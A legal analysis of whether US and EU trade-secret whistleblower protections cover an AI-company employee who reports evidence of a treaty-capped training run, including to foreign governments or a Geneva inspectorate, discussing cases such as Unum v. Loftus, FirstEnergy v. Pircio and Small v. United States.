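Timothy Loftus was a director at Unum, an insurance company. On 21 September 2016, the company's lawyers interviewed him in an internal investigation of its claims practices. Over the next eight days, security cameras recorded him leaving the office with boxes, a briefcase and shopping bags of documents, and then with his work laptop. He gave the documents to his lawyer. About a month later he returned the laptop, but not the documents. Unum sued, and Loftus asked the judge to dismiss the case under the immunity.

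Judge Timothy Hillman refused to dismiss the case against Loftus. At the start of a case, a judge deciding whether to dismiss it generally has to accept the facts alleged in the plaintiff's complaint, and a defence can succeed only if the complaint and a few other permitted documents already establish it. Those documents did not show what Loftus had taken, whether all of it had gone to his lawyer, or whether he planned to use it for anything else. Loftus had not filed a whistleblower case, and the judge noted that it was still unclear what violation he was reporting.

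Hillman also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court by the next day, destroy their copies and give nothing to third parties without permission. They had to state under oath whether anyone else had received copies. This order rested on Unum's claim for conversion (wrongfully keeping someone else's property), which the immunity does not cover. The judge also gave some weight to the interests of Unum's customers, because the documents probably included their health records.

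In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Menell criticized the decision. Congress had called the rule an "immunity", and in his view it works like a vaccine, preventing liability before litigation begins. He compared it with the qualified immunity of police officers, which the Supreme Court has described as an immunity from suit rather than a "mere defense". If a company can force an employee through a lawsuit simply by questioning their motives, employees will be afraid to consult a lawyer, and Congress set out to remove that fear.

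He also thought it unfair to fault Loftus for not having filed a case. Nearly every whistleblower begins by taking documents to a lawyer, and a False Claims Act case is supposed to begin without the company's knowledge. The order to list every recipient could alert a company to an investigation before the government was ready to reveal it.

Menell proposed instead that the employee swear to having disclosed the documents only to officials or an attorney, in confidence and solely to report or investigate a violation. The company would then lose unless it produced concrete evidence to the contrary.

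Judges have not adopted this. Calabrese, who ruled for the employee in Ohio, still wrote that immunity was "without question" an affirmative defence, meaning one that the defendant must raise and prove. WilmerHale cites rulings from Texas in 2021 and Tennessee in 2022 that also put the burden on the defendant. The statute's wording gives these courts some support, because it provides that an individual "shall not be held" liable but does not bar anyone from suing them. The comparison with the police does not settle the matter, since an officer must also raise qualified immunity as a defence. The difference is that courts try to decide qualified immunity early.

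Menell is therefore more persuasive on timing and evidence. Only the employee and the lawyer know exactly what passed between them, so it is reasonable to ask the employee for a sworn account. It is much less reasonable to let the company search the employee's affairs for months in the hope of finding another motive. A court could adopt most of Menell's procedure under the existing rules by hearing an early motion for summary judgment, in which a judge decides on the evidence without a trial. This would have suited *Unum*, where Loftus or his lawyer could have supplied most of the missing facts.

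Until courts do this, an early dismissal depends on what the judge is able to read at the start. The known rulings on such motions include these:

| Case | Who sued first | What the judge could tell at the start | Trade-secret claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unum v. Loftus* (2016) | The company | Not what he took, or whether all of it went to his lawyer | Continued |
| *Christian v. Lannett* (2018) | The employee | She gave the documents to her lawyers under a discovery order | Dismissed |
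| *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018) | The company | Not what she told the state agency, or whether she did so in confidence | Continued |
| *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020) | The employee | Not whether the documents he emailed to himself ever reached a lawyer | Continued |
| *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* (2021) | The companies | The files went only to his lawyer and, through the lawyer, to officials | Dismissed |

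The two later rulings in the table weaken IPWatchdog's advice that companies sue first so that their complaint sets the facts the judge may consider. Garcia sued first and still failed to get the claim dismissed. Pircio won even though the companies had sued him, because they attached a letter from his lawyer to their complaint, which allowed the judge to rely on it. The letter, sent the day after Clearsulting demanded that he delete the files, said Pircio had shared them only with his lawyer and, through the lawyer, with government officials.

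A company that has read the *FirstEnergy* ruling will probably leave such a letter out. An employee's lawyer should still write one, because judges may also consider a document that the complaint refers to and that is central to the claims. Foley & Lardner suggest that Loftus might have done better to file an answer giving his own account and then move for judgment on the pleadings. The judge would then have seen his account, but would still have had to accept Unum's version wherever the two conflicted.

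No decision from 2024 to 2026 appears to have changed this pattern, and companies still bring these claims against employees who sue them. Bloomberg Law's *Insomnia Cookies Advances Most Counterclaims in Manager Wage Row* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a federal court in Missouri allowed the company to pursue a manager for misappropriating trade secrets. He had allegedly taken financial records before joining a lawsuit over unpaid overtime. It is not clear whether he relied on the immunity. All the rulings in the table come from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges. The one related appeal, in *Sorensen*, ended without any mention of the immunity.

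An employee can also face a seizure order or prosecution before any judge considers the immunity. In extraordinary circumstances, the *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* allows a court to order the seizure of files without first hearing from the person who holds them. The company must show, among other things, that it is likely to prove misappropriation by improper means, and the court must hold a hearing within seven days. In criminal cases, according to WilmerHale, prosecutors alone decide before charges whether to treat someone as immune. In March 2024, the federal prosecutors for San Francisco and Silicon Valley began a pilot program that offers non-prosecution agreements to some people who report crimes, including ones they took part in. Such an agreement could help an employee who had joined in the wrongdoing, but it requires substantial assistance in return.

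### Files the employee had no permission to open

Paragraph (5) provides that the immunity does not authorise, or limit liability for, acts that other laws prohibit, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". FirstEnergy and Clearsulting relied heavily on this paragraph. They argued that the immunity covers disclosure, but that Pircio had also acquired the files wrongfully by opening documents unrelated to his work.

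Calabrese rejected this. Acquiring a secret is misappropriation only if someone used "improper means", and the Act's definition of that term mentions theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage, but not exceeding one's permissions on a computer system. The only breach of secrecy in the complaint was the disclosure to the lawyer and the government, which the immunity protected. Otherwise, he reasoned, the law would excuse a whistleblower for handing over a document but punish them for acquiring it. He read paragraph (5) as preserving other laws, such as the federal statute against computer hacking, rather than limiting the immunity from trade-secret claims.

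The result fits the purpose of the Act, but the second step is open to challenge. The definition begins with "includes", which normally introduces examples rather than a complete list. The companies had also failed to allege theft, and a better-advised company would allege it. IPWatchdog advises companies to find out at once whether the whistleblower had authority to acquire the information, because in its view the immunity does not excuse an unlawful acquisition. An employee who reads the compute logs through an ordinary work account is in a much stronger position than one who borrows a colleague's password. Claims over contracts, property and computer access can survive in either case.

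### The duty to tell employees

Menell also wanted confidentiality agreements to mention the exception, since employees can't rely on a rule they don't know about. Congress adopted the idea and required employers to give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. "Employee" here includes individual contractors and consultants. An employer can meet the requirement by referring to a company policy on reporting suspected violations. The duty applies to contracts signed or updated after 11 May 2016, which presumably include nearly every contract at today's AI companies.

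The penalty for omitting the notice is modest. When someone misappropriates a trade secret wilfully and maliciously, a court may award the company exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary damages, plus legal fees. Under the federal Act, a company cannot recover either from an employee it did not notify. If the ordinary damages were $3 million, the most it could win would fall from $9 million plus fees to $3 million. In *Xoran v. Luick* (2017), a federal court in Michigan denied a company both remedies for this reason.

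An employer that omits the notice can still obtain an injunction and ordinary damages, and the omission does not make the employee's disclosure lawful. The penalty applies only to remedies under the federal Act, so a company might still seek extra damages under state law.

An employer that includes the notice in a contract can give the employee more protection than Congress required. Clearsulting had written the immunity into Pircio's employment agreement, so Calabrese held that the company could not sue Pircio for breach of contract over conduct that the immunity protected, even though the statute mentions only liability under trade-secret law. A clause that incorporates the immunity may therefore give an employee of an AI company a defence to a contract claim that the statute does not provide, and the exact wording of the agreement is worth checking before disclosing anything.

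## Whether the US immunity covers foreign governments and treaty bodies

No court appears to have decided whether the immunity covers disclosures to a foreign government or treaty body, and none of the employees in the American cases so far had sent records abroad. Any answer must therefore be inferred from the statute's wording and purpose, and from decisions on similar wording. A report sent directly to a foreign government or treaty body almost certainly falls outside the immunity, but some less direct routes are more likely to be covered.

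### The words of the list

Apart from an attorney, only "a Federal, State, or local government official" may receive a confidential report. The employee's lawyer could try to argue that, read literally, this phrase includes foreign officials, since none of its adjectives is expressly limited to the United States. Germany has a federal government, Geneva has local officials, and treaties use "State" to mean a country.

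The rest of the sentence defeats this argument. It gives immunity from liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law", where "Federal" and "State" must refer to American law because Congress cannot excuse anyone from liability under German law. The two words are unlikely to have a different meaning elsewhere in the same sentence. Paragraph (5) makes it even harder to read foreign officials into the list, since it preserves liability for otherwise unlawful acts "except as expressly provided", and Congress did not expressly include them.

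Other parts of the same chapter of the U.S. Code show how Congress referred to governments when it had American or foreign ones in mind:

| Provision | Words used | What they identify |
|---|---|---|
| The 1996 reporting exception, replaced in 2016 | A "governmental entity of the United States", of a state or of a state's subdivision | Who could receive a report |
| § 1833(b)(1), since 2016 | "Federal, State, or local government official" | Who may receive a report now |
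| § 1831 | "any foreign government, foreign instrumentality, or foreign agent" | Who must stand to benefit for the crime of economic espionage |
| § 1839(2) | "officer, employee, proxy, servant, delegate, or representative of a foreign government" | Who counts as a foreign agent |

The employee could argue that Congress widened the list in 2016 by dropping "of the United States", but a simpler explanation is that Congress used "local" as a shorter way of writing "political subdivision of a State". In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Menell, whose article led to the amendment, discussed only American enforcement schemes, such as the False Claims Act and the SEC's whistleblower programme. Nothing in the post suggests that Congress meant to add foreign governments.

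Congress also left the defined term for a foreign official, "foreign agent", out of the list of permitted recipients. Under § 1839, that term includes an official at a foreign ministry, and § 1831 is meant to keep foreign agents from benefiting from American trade secrets. Congress could still have made an exception for disclosures to these officials, but it would probably have done so explicitly.

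Under 18 U.S.C. § 1839(1), an organisation is a "foreign instrumentality" if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or dominates it. A treaty inspectorate run jointly by dozens of countries, including the United States, might not meet that test. But its staff still wouldn't be federal, state or local officials, even if some were American citizens.

Congress has named foreign authorities when it wanted them to receive evidence. A 1994 law on competition cases, codified in the U.S. Code's *Jurisdiction of district courts of United States*, lets a court order someone to produce documents to help a "foreign antitrust authority". The documents go first to the US Attorney General, and a mutual assistance agreement must be in force. The next section, *Limitations on authority*, excludes some evidence, including certain grand jury material. Congress set these limits even on documents that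 pass through US officials, so it is unlikely to have let any employee send trade secrets to any foreign government without saying so.

### *Small v. United States*

The closest authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Small v. United States* (2005). A Japanese court had convicted Gary Small of trying to smuggle pistols, a rifle and ammunition into Japan. After his release, he bought a gun in Pennsylvania, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law that bars anyone "convicted in any court" of a sufficiently serious crime from possessing a gun. The Court held, by five votes to three, that "any court" meant any American court.

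Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, assumed that Congress generally has domestic concerns in mind. He added that foreign convictions are a less reliable sign that someone is dangerous, because some countries punish conduct that American law permits, as the Soviet Union did with private business, and some hold trials that Americans would consider unfair. Judges and prosecutors who knew little about foreign law would struggle to decide which convictions should count. In 2024, a federal court in New York still cited the U.S. Supreme Court's holding.

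If even "any court" means an American court, it is easier to read a list that begins with "Federal, State" as limited to American governments. The justices' reasoning supports this. Breyer pointed out that the gun law exempts people convicted of "Federal or State" antitrust offences but not people convicted of Canadian ones. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought "any court" did include Japanese courts, partly because Congress had written "Federal" and "State" elsewhere when it wanted to restrict a provision to American law. All eight justices who took part therefore read "Federal or State" as excluding foreign law. They did not have to decide what those words meant, so a lower court interpreting § 1833(b) would not be bound by their reading, but it would need a good reason to differ.

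The employee has two replies. First, Breyer called his approach an assumption that language, context, history or purpose could displace, and he suggested that foreign convictions might matter more in a law on immigration or terrorism. A chapter that covers economic espionage also concerns foreign countries. But its purpose is to keep American secrets out of foreign hands, which makes the list less likely to include foreign officials.

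The other reply is that *Small* helped the defendant by narrowing a criminal prohibition, whereas reading the immunity as domestic only would hurt a defendant. In a prosecution, American judges usually resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. That principle would help if the list had two reasonable meanings, but a second is hard to find.

### Who has a duty to keep the secret

The immunity's purpose also favours excluding foreign governments and treaty bodies, though less decisively than its wording. Menell's scheme relied on recipients who already had a legal duty to protect trade secrets. Federal officials have that duty partly under 18 U.S.C. § 1905. An official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and must lose their job. The section does not apply to foreign officials or the staff of international organisations,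 so American prosecutors could not use it against an official in Paris who passed the run configuration to a French AI company.

However, § 1905 does not cover state and local officials either, and Congress listed them anyway. Menell referred to duties under both state and federal law, so the argument from purpose has to be that every listed official owes a duty of secrecy under some American law. The employee could answer that a treaty might impose an equally strict duty on its inspectors.

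As a matter of policy, that is a good answer. But an American judge would have to decide, for each body, whether the foreign secrecy rules were strict enough and were enforced. The majority in *Small* was reluctant to give judges a similar task with foreign convictions. The employee would also have to predict the judge's decision before sending anything. The statute's purpose is therefore a strong argument against covering a foreign government that wants to help its own AI companies, and a weaker one against covering a specialist inspectorate with strict confidentiality rules, though the wording of the list excludes both.

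### Reaching an American official through a foreign body

The immunity covers a report that reaches an American official "either directly or indirectly". If the employee sends the compute logs to the inspectorate in Geneva, and the inspectorate forwards them to the US Department of Commerce, the employee could claim to have reported to the department indirectly.

There is something to this. The statute lists attorneys separately, so "indirectly" would add little if only lawyers could carry a report.

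Besides forwarding the report, the inspectorate would read the logs, keep them and perhaps open an investigation, which is probably why the employee chose it. Giving it the logs would therefore be a separate disclosure, which would not become lawful because a copy later reached Washington. Judge Calabrese's approach in *FirstEnergy* would not help the employee, because he inferred a proper purpose from the fact that the files had gone only to a lawyer and the government.

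The employee's claim would be much stronger if they encrypted the logs so that only a named American official could open them, and the inspectorate passed them on unread. But the inspectorate would then learn nothing from the logs, so this route is weak for any employee who wants the inspectorate to use them.

### Foreign lawyers

An employee in Dublin would naturally consult an Irish solicitor. The statute refers to "an attorney" and does not require an American licence. The solicitor should qualify on Thomas's reasoning in *Small*, because Congress restricted the officials on the list but not the attorneys. A judge following Breyer's reasoning would presume that Congress meant American attorneys unless there was evidence to the contrary.

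A court would probably treat a foreign lawyer who was advising the employee as an attorney under the immunity, although the point is untested. Solicitors have a duty to keep their clients' secrets, so consulting one is consistent with Menell's scheme. Section 1837 also applies the whole chapter to some conduct abroad. If an American company can sue someone under the chapter for what they did in Dublin, that person clearly needs advice there. Consulting an American lawyer would still be safer.

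The immunity would protect the consultation. It would not protect the employee if the solicitor forwarded the logs to the inspectorate in Geneva on the employee's instructions, because the employee would then have disclosed them to a recipient who is not on the list. A judge would probably also treat giving the logs to a lawyer on the inspectorate's own staff as a disclosure to the inspectorate. That lawyer is literally "an attorney", but would owe their duties to the inspectorate and would be expected to share the logs with its technical staff.

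### Sealed filings abroad

The separate protection for documents filed under seal in "a lawsuit or other proceeding" also does not specify whether foreign proceedings count. *Small* is a more serious obstacle here, because the Court refused to read a general reference to courts as including foreign ones. The subsection's heading refers to "a court filing", which does not help the employee either.

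The employee could again rely on § 1837 and add that a seal protects the company's secret wherever the court sits. The strength of that argument would depend on whether the foreign court had restricted access to the file. Section 1835 requires American courts hearing cases under the chapter to make the orders needed to keep trade secrets confidential, but Congress cannot impose that duty on an Irish court. An employee suing over dismissal in Dublin would have a reasonable argument if they had first obtained an order closing the file to outsiders, but not if they had merely written "confidential" on the documents.

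The immunity is less likely to cover a filing with a treaty body. A "proceeding" normally has parties, a record and someone with power to decide, so a tip sent through an inspectorate's website would probably not count. Many international tribunals do not hear individuals. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, decides cases only between states, so the employee could not file the logs there even under seal.

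### American officials inside the treaty system

Suppose the US Department of Energy lends one of its engineers to the inspectorate for two years, and the employee sends the logs to that engineer. If the engineer stays on the department's payroll, they are still a federal employee, and § 1905 arguably applies to them. The company would reply that the engineer received the logs as an inspector, on behalf of an organisation that is not on the list. The statute does not specify whether "official" refers to a person's status or to the role in which they receive a report.

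The employee would have a stronger case if they wrote to the engineer at the department and sent no copy to anyone at the inspectorate. They would have almost no case if the engineer had resigned from the department to join the inspectorate. Even in the first situation, writing to the engineer is riskier than writing to another department official, who has no second role that the company could cite.

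The claim to immunity is much stronger for a disclosure to a US national contact point. Treaties often require each member to name an office that deals with the treaty body, and the United States might put its office in the Department of Commerce. The staff would be federal officials even when doing treaty work. Since 2016, the employee has not needed to show that the office had authority over the suspected violation. A contact point in another country would not qualify, because its staff would be foreign officials.

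An employee who reports to an American official does not lose the immunity by knowing that the office will send the logs to Geneva. The company might call this indirect reporting to a foreign body, but "indirectly" expands the ways in which a report can reach an American official. Other provisions govern the office's transfer of the logs. Section 1905 permits disclosures that the law authorises, and § 1833(a)(1) exempts otherwise lawful government activity from the chapter. Arranging the transfer personally would still be risky for the employee, because the company could then argue that the American office was only a cover.

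This route is weak in practice because the office may do nothing. A government has little reason to forward the evidence if it does not want to admit that one of its companies has broken the cap, and the immunity gives the employee no way to force it to.

### Whether a treaty breach is a "violation of law"

The employee must disclose to a permitted recipient and must also be reporting a suspected violation of law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) is the leading decision on when a treaty counts as law in American courts.

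A Texas court sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. In 2004, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners, including Medellín, that they could contact their consulate. It required the United States to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to the judgment. The Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the memorandum was binding law in American courts.

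Under *Medellín*, a treaty becomes domestic law if Congress passes a statute to implement it or if the treaty is "self-executing", which means that it takes effect as federal law as soon as the United States ratifies it. Whether a treaty is self-executing depends heavily on its wording. In the United Nations Charter, each member undertakes "to comply" with ICJ decisions in its cases. The Supreme Court read this as a promise that governments would act later, not as an instruction to judges.

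Courts would probably read a treaty in which each country "undertakes to prevent" training runs above 10²⁶ operations the same way. Until Congress acted, an American company could exceed the cap without violating American law, even though the United States might be breaking its promise to other countries. The president could not make the cap domestic law just by declaring it binding, because the Court held that turning such a treaty into domestic law is up to Congress. The president could still use powers that Congress had already granted, such as imposing conditions on federal contracts if a statute allowed it.

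If the treaty were self-executing and its cap applied to companies, the employee would have a violation to report. The Court noted a presumption that even self-executing treaties do not give private people rights they can enforce in court, but that should not matter here because the employee would be defending a lawsuit rather than suing to enforce the cap. A later federal statute could override the cap, so a lawyer would need to check that the cap was still in force.

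If the cap is not domestic law, the employee could argue that they were reporting a violation of international law by the United States, which had failed to stop the company. Section 1833(b) refers to a "violation of law" without adding "Federal or State", although Congress used those words earlier in the same sentence. The Court in *Medellín* also accepted that the ICJ judgment created an obligation under international law.

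This argument is possible but weak. Congress took the phrase "suspected violation of law" from the 1996 exception, which required the American body receiving the report to have authority over the violation. That history suggests Congress was thinking of laws that American authorities enforce. The assumption in *Small* also supports this reading. The employee would have a somewhat better argument if Ireland had enacted the cap and the company's Irish subsidiary had exceeded it, because the company itself would then have broken a law. Even so, the report would have to go to an American official, and no court appears to have decided whether a violation of foreign law is enough.

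If Congress passed an act implementing the cap, the employee would clearly have a violation to report, but the inspectorate would still be missing from the list unless Congress added it.

### The older public-policy defence

An employee without the immunity might instead rely on the privilege that some judges recognised before 2016. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995) describes it most clearly. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics whose Restatements summarise the rules that American judges have developed in their decisions. Courts often follow the Restatements but don't have to.

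According to the Restatement, it is unclear how far people are liable for disclosing a trade secret without exploiting it commercially. A court is likely to excuse the disclosure of information relevant to public health or safety, a crime or other legal wrong, or "other matters of substantial public concern". The result depends on the circumstances of each case, under the test that Menell called murky.

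This privilege has the advantage for disclosures abroad that it neither limits them to listed recipients nor requires the disclosed conduct to be illegal. An employee could invoke it after telling a foreign health agency that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, even if no law prohibited the model's release. Breaching a cap set by a treaty could qualify as a matter of substantial public concern whether or not Congress had implemented the treaty.

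Suppose the employee read the logs through an ordinary work account and gave the inspectorate, in confidence, only the number of chips, the dates, the utilisation figure and enough detail to show that this was a single run. The circumstances would mostly favour the employee, but much less so if the employee had copied the whole folder and sent it to a foreign ministry. The Restatement treats even a private disclosure as potentially harmful, because it makes unauthorised use and further leaks more likely. It also supports liability for someone whose main aim was to harm the company, such as a dismissed employee who publishes its secrets in revenge.

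Varadarajan is much more pessimistic in *Trade Secret Fair Use*, arguing that trade-secret law has no clear doctrines that account for the social benefits of unauthorised use and makes no allowance for a departing employee who discloses public health risks. The American Law Institute was partly predicting what judges would do, so both may be right. A sympathetic judge might recognise the privilege, but an employee cannot count on it.

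The privilege probably has its best chance against a claim under state law. Most states have adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law, and the Restatement's rules are meant to be consistent with it. Against a federal claim, the company would argue that Congress decided in 2016 which disclosures to protect and that judges cannot add more. The employee would reply that Congress wanted to give whistleblowers more protection because the privilege was so uncertain, and that the immunity does not abolish the privilege. The employee's account fits the history better, but a company can bring federal and state claims together, and the employee would need a defence to each.

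The Restatement's trade-secret rules do not apply to claims for breach of contract, and its definition of a trade secret applies in criminal cases only by analogy. An employee charged with economic espionage could therefore not rely much on the privilege. In a civil case, the public interest might still affect the remedy. Before ordering someone to stop disclosing a secret, a judge following the Restatement would consider the public's interests and any related misconduct by the company. The judge could find the employee liable for sending the logs but decline to bar the employee from answering the inspectorate's questions.

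## Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive

An employee who discloses a trade secret to someone outside the American list of recipients may still have a defence in Europe under Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. That defence depends mainly on what the employee revealed and why.

### The four grounds

Article 5 requires member states to ensure that courts dismiss an application for trade-secret remedies if the acquisition, use or disclosure of the secret falls under any of four exceptions.

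| Ground | What the person sued must show | Value to an employee who reports abroad |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Freedom of expression | They were exercising the right to freedom of expression and information in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights | Possible, especially if the conduct revealed was dangerous but not clearly wrongful |
| (b) Revealing wrongdoing | They were revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, and acted to protect the general public interest | The main defence |
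| (c) Workers' representatives | A worker told the workforce's representatives, who needed the information to do their job | Little, because an inspectorate does not represent the workforce |
| (d) Other legitimate interests | They were protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises | Possible, if that law recognises an interest in enforcing the treaty |

Article 5 applies to requests for urgent interim orders as well as claims for damages, so an employee can raise it within days of being sued. The employee may then have to prove their purpose with whatever documents and statements a lawyer can gather in that time. Dubey notes that the interim stage often decides these disputes.

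Article 5 also excuses more kinds of conduct than the US immunity, which covers only disclosure. Article 4 of the Directive makes it unlawful to acquire a secret by opening or copying files without authorisation. If the employee did this to reveal wrongdoing, ground (b) defeats the trade-secret claims over both the copying and the report, but it does not prevent prosecution for unlawful computer access. The employee must have had this purpose at the time of each act. Someone who copied the logs in March to impress a new employer, and decided in June to report them, would have a defence for the report but probably not for the copying.

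The word "use" matters most to the people who receive the records. The exception is not limited to employees or to information learned at work (Sandeen and Mylly, 2020, *Trade Secrets and the Right to Information*). A research group that helped the inspectorate interpret the logs could therefore rely on its own purpose of exposing the breach if the company sued it. A foreign ministry could not use the exception to pass the run configuration to its country's leading AI company, because doing so would not expose the breach.

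### The fight over the wording

The Commission's 2013 proposal would have excused a whistleblower only if disclosing the secret was "necessary" to reveal the misconduct. According to Sandeen and Mylly, commentators thought this excluded some disclosures that served the public interest but were not strictly needed. The final text has no necessity requirement in ground (b) but keeps one in ground (c).

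National governments were more concerned with keeping their freedom to protect companies. *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a note from the Council of the European Union, where those governments negotiate, records that they wanted to be able to adopt stricter national rules. They accepted that such rules would have to respect the Directive's safeguards, particularly the rights of defendants. They also insisted on keeping criminal law out of the Directive.

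Parliament then secured the broader exceptions in the draft agreed in December 2015. IP-Watch's *EU Trade Secrets Deal Wins Wary Support From Industry, Free Speech Advocates* (2015) reported the Council's assurance that the draft would not restrict investigative journalism.

Opposition grew again before the final vote in April 2016. Newspapers had just begun publishing the Panama Papers, a huge leak from a law firm that set up offshore companies. Greens/EFA, the Parliament's green and regionalist group, said in *Trade secrets* that it had proposed delaying the vote until the Directive could be combined with a law protecting whistleblowers. The main centre-right and centre-left groups refused. On the day of the vote, EPHA, a public-health campaign group, warned in *European Parliament's vote turns health into a trade secret* (2016) that the new law would gag journalists and whistleblowers.

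That warning is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 5, but an exception that helps employees only after the company has sued may still leave them afraid to report. Abazi (2016) asked whether the Directive might make whistleblowers more vulnerable for a similar reason, and was concerned that they would have to prove their disclosure was in the public interest. The separate whistleblower law that the Greens wanted followed three years later.

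### Misconduct that breaks no law

Ground (b) covers "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity". If it covered only illegal activity, "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" would be redundant, so the exception must extend to some lawful conduct. The Directive does not define how far it extends.

The German government wrote in the explanatory notes to its 2018 bill transposing the Directive that a company's activities abroad might count as misconduct if the public regards them that way, even if they are lawful in the country concerned. It gave child labour and production methods that damage people's health as examples, and added that people often see systematic and dishonest tax avoidance as unethical too. The notes do not bind courts, even in Germany, but they are a considered reading by a government that had helped negotiate the Directive.

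On this reading, the employee in the invented case does not need to show that the treaty's cap binds the company, or to point to some other violation of law, as the US immunity requires. A European judge could treat the false declaration as misconduct even if no statute required a true one, because most people would agree that a company should not give an arms-control inspectorate about half the real figure.

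The exception is harder to apply to a danger that the company has not lied about, such as the lawful release of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Sandeen and Mylly consider a threat to public health a legitimate reason for whistleblowing. But ground (b) covers the revelation of misconduct, and the company would argue that it had made a difficult judgement about an acceptable risk. The employee's case would be much stronger if the release broke the company's own published safety policy, or if managers had hidden internal test results from the people who approved it. Otherwise, ground (a) may be the better defence.

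The Directive also does not specify whose misconduct the employee must reveal. A technician at a data-centre firm might have logs proving that one of the firm's customers exceeded the cap. If the firm sued over the logs, the exception could still apply even though the firm itself had done nothing wrong.

### Purpose and honest mistakes

The person sued must have "acted for the purpose of protecting the general public interest". Article 5 does not include the word "solely", as the US immunity does, so an employee who resented the company or hoped for a reward could still argue that they acted to protect the public. Dubey interprets the condition as excluding disclosures motivated by personal gain or malice. That is clearly right where gain or malice was the only motive, but the text leaves open whether a person with mixed motives meets the condition.

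The campaign group Xnet opposes any test of motive. It argues that the truth of the reported facts is what matters, and that a report can expose a grave injustice whatever the intentions of the person making it. This argument is strong when the recipient is a regulator that will check the evidence and keep it confidential, but weaker when the recipient could profit from the secret. A spy can also hand over true information about wrongdoing, and purpose is one of the few things that would distinguish the spy from a whistleblower.

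Recital 20 suggests that ground (b) normally requires the misconduct to be real, even if the employee honestly believed it was. The recital allows a court to make an exception for someone who "had every reason to believe in good faith" that their conduct met the Directive's criteria, which would hardly be necessary if ground (b) already covered mistakes. However, the words "for revealing misconduct" could describe only what the employee was trying to do, in which case a mistaken report would qualify.

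The recital permits judges to excuse a mistake but does not require them to. Its phrase "every reason to believe" also sounds more demanding than the American statute, which covers any "suspected" violation. The recital may be more generous about mistakes of law, though. It refers to a belief that the employee's *conduct* met the criteria, so it could cover someone who reasonably believed that a lawful practice was misconduct.

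In the invented case, suppose the 40% utilisation figure turns out to be the peak, and the average over the 90 days was 25%. The real total would then be

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just under the cap. An employee who had read the dashboard's label and checked several days of logs would have a good claim to the court's indulgence, and one who had copied a single number from a slide would not. Even then, the company would have declared 8 × 10²⁵ operations and used about a fifth more. An employee who had reported both the suspected breach and the suspected false declaration would have been right about the declaration, and might not need the recital at all.

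Sandeen and Mylly think the burden of proof is not overly heavy if judges use this flexibility. Nobody can be sure in advance that judges will, so it is safer for an employee to write down, before sending anything, what they believe the logs show, how they checked it and why they think the public is at risk.

### No named recipient and no order of channels

Ground (b) excuses "revealing" wrongdoing without specifying to whom, and nothing in the text excludes a foreign government or treaty body. Ground (c), by contrast, covers disclosures by workers "to their representatives", which suggests that the drafters named a recipient when they wanted to restrict an exception to one. Ground (b) also does not require the employee to complain to a manager or a national authority first.

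The exception's application to the press supports this reading. A journalist who publishes evidence of wrongdoing reveals it to everyone, including foreign governments, and nothing in ground (b) prevents the journalist or their source from relying on it. It would be strange to protect publication but not a confidential report of the same facts to an inspectorate in Geneva, which would harm the company far less.

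The company can fairly question whether a report to a single government served the public interest. Publication lets citizens, competitors and regulators judge the company's conduct, whereas a secret report to one foreign ministry lets only that ministry act, perhaps only for its own benefit. But this argument does not justify reading a list of permitted recipients into ground (b).

The company might also cite the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which treats disclosing trade secrets as lawful if the reporter meets its conditions, including its rules on reporting channels. It would argue that those channels now govern all reports of wrongdoing. Sandeen and Mylly disagree, noting that the 2019 law leaves the Trade Secrets Directive's exceptions in place for cases outside its scope. They argue that courts should not interpret those exceptions more narrowly because of the 2019 law. An employee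 who skips the official channels loses the protection that comes with them but can still rely on Article 5.

### Whose public interest

The phrase "general public interest" could refer to the public of one country, of the EU or of the whole world. Recital 21 gives public safety, consumer protection, public health and environmental protection as examples, and does not limit them to a particular territory. The German notes' example of exposing child labour abroad also suggests that the public interest can extend beyond national borders, since the people who benefit are mostly not German.

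If Ireland or the EU had joined the treaty, an Irish judge would have little difficulty. The state would already have decided that compliance with the cap mattered to its public, and it would have helped create the inspectorate to check compliance.

The employee would have more to prove if only the United States and China were parties to the treaty. The company could argue that the cap reflected a policy of two foreign governments, which the EU had chosen not to adopt. The employee should then rely less on the breach and more on the danger the cap was meant to prevent, since an AI model too dangerous for the parties to allow could presumably also harm people in Dublin.

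A government's wish to catch up with foreign AI companies is probably not a "general" public interest, even if its own citizens would benefit. A judge would therefore want to know what the recipient could do with the information. An inspectorate can demand an inspection and a treaty partner can make a formal complaint, but a government outside the treaty may have only a commercial or military use for the logs.

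### An extract or the full log

Although Parliament and the Council removed the word "necessary", the exception may still not cover everything an employee sends. Under Recital 20, trade secrets lose protection only "insofar as directly relevant misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity is revealed". Sandeen and Mylly conclude that this brings ground (b) very close to the Commission's original version. They also report that the Finnish government, in its bill transposing the Directive, interpreted the exception as covering secrets only as far as needed to reveal the wrongdoing.

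Under that test, the employee could probably send the number of chips, the dates, the utilisation figure and the job names showing that the chips worked on one model. The test would not protect disclosure of the crashes or abandoned settings. If the employee sent the whole folder, the words "insofar as" suggest that a judge should dismiss the claim for the relevant entries and allow it to continue for the rest. Sending the extra material would also cast doubt on the employee's purpose, as it would under the US immunity.

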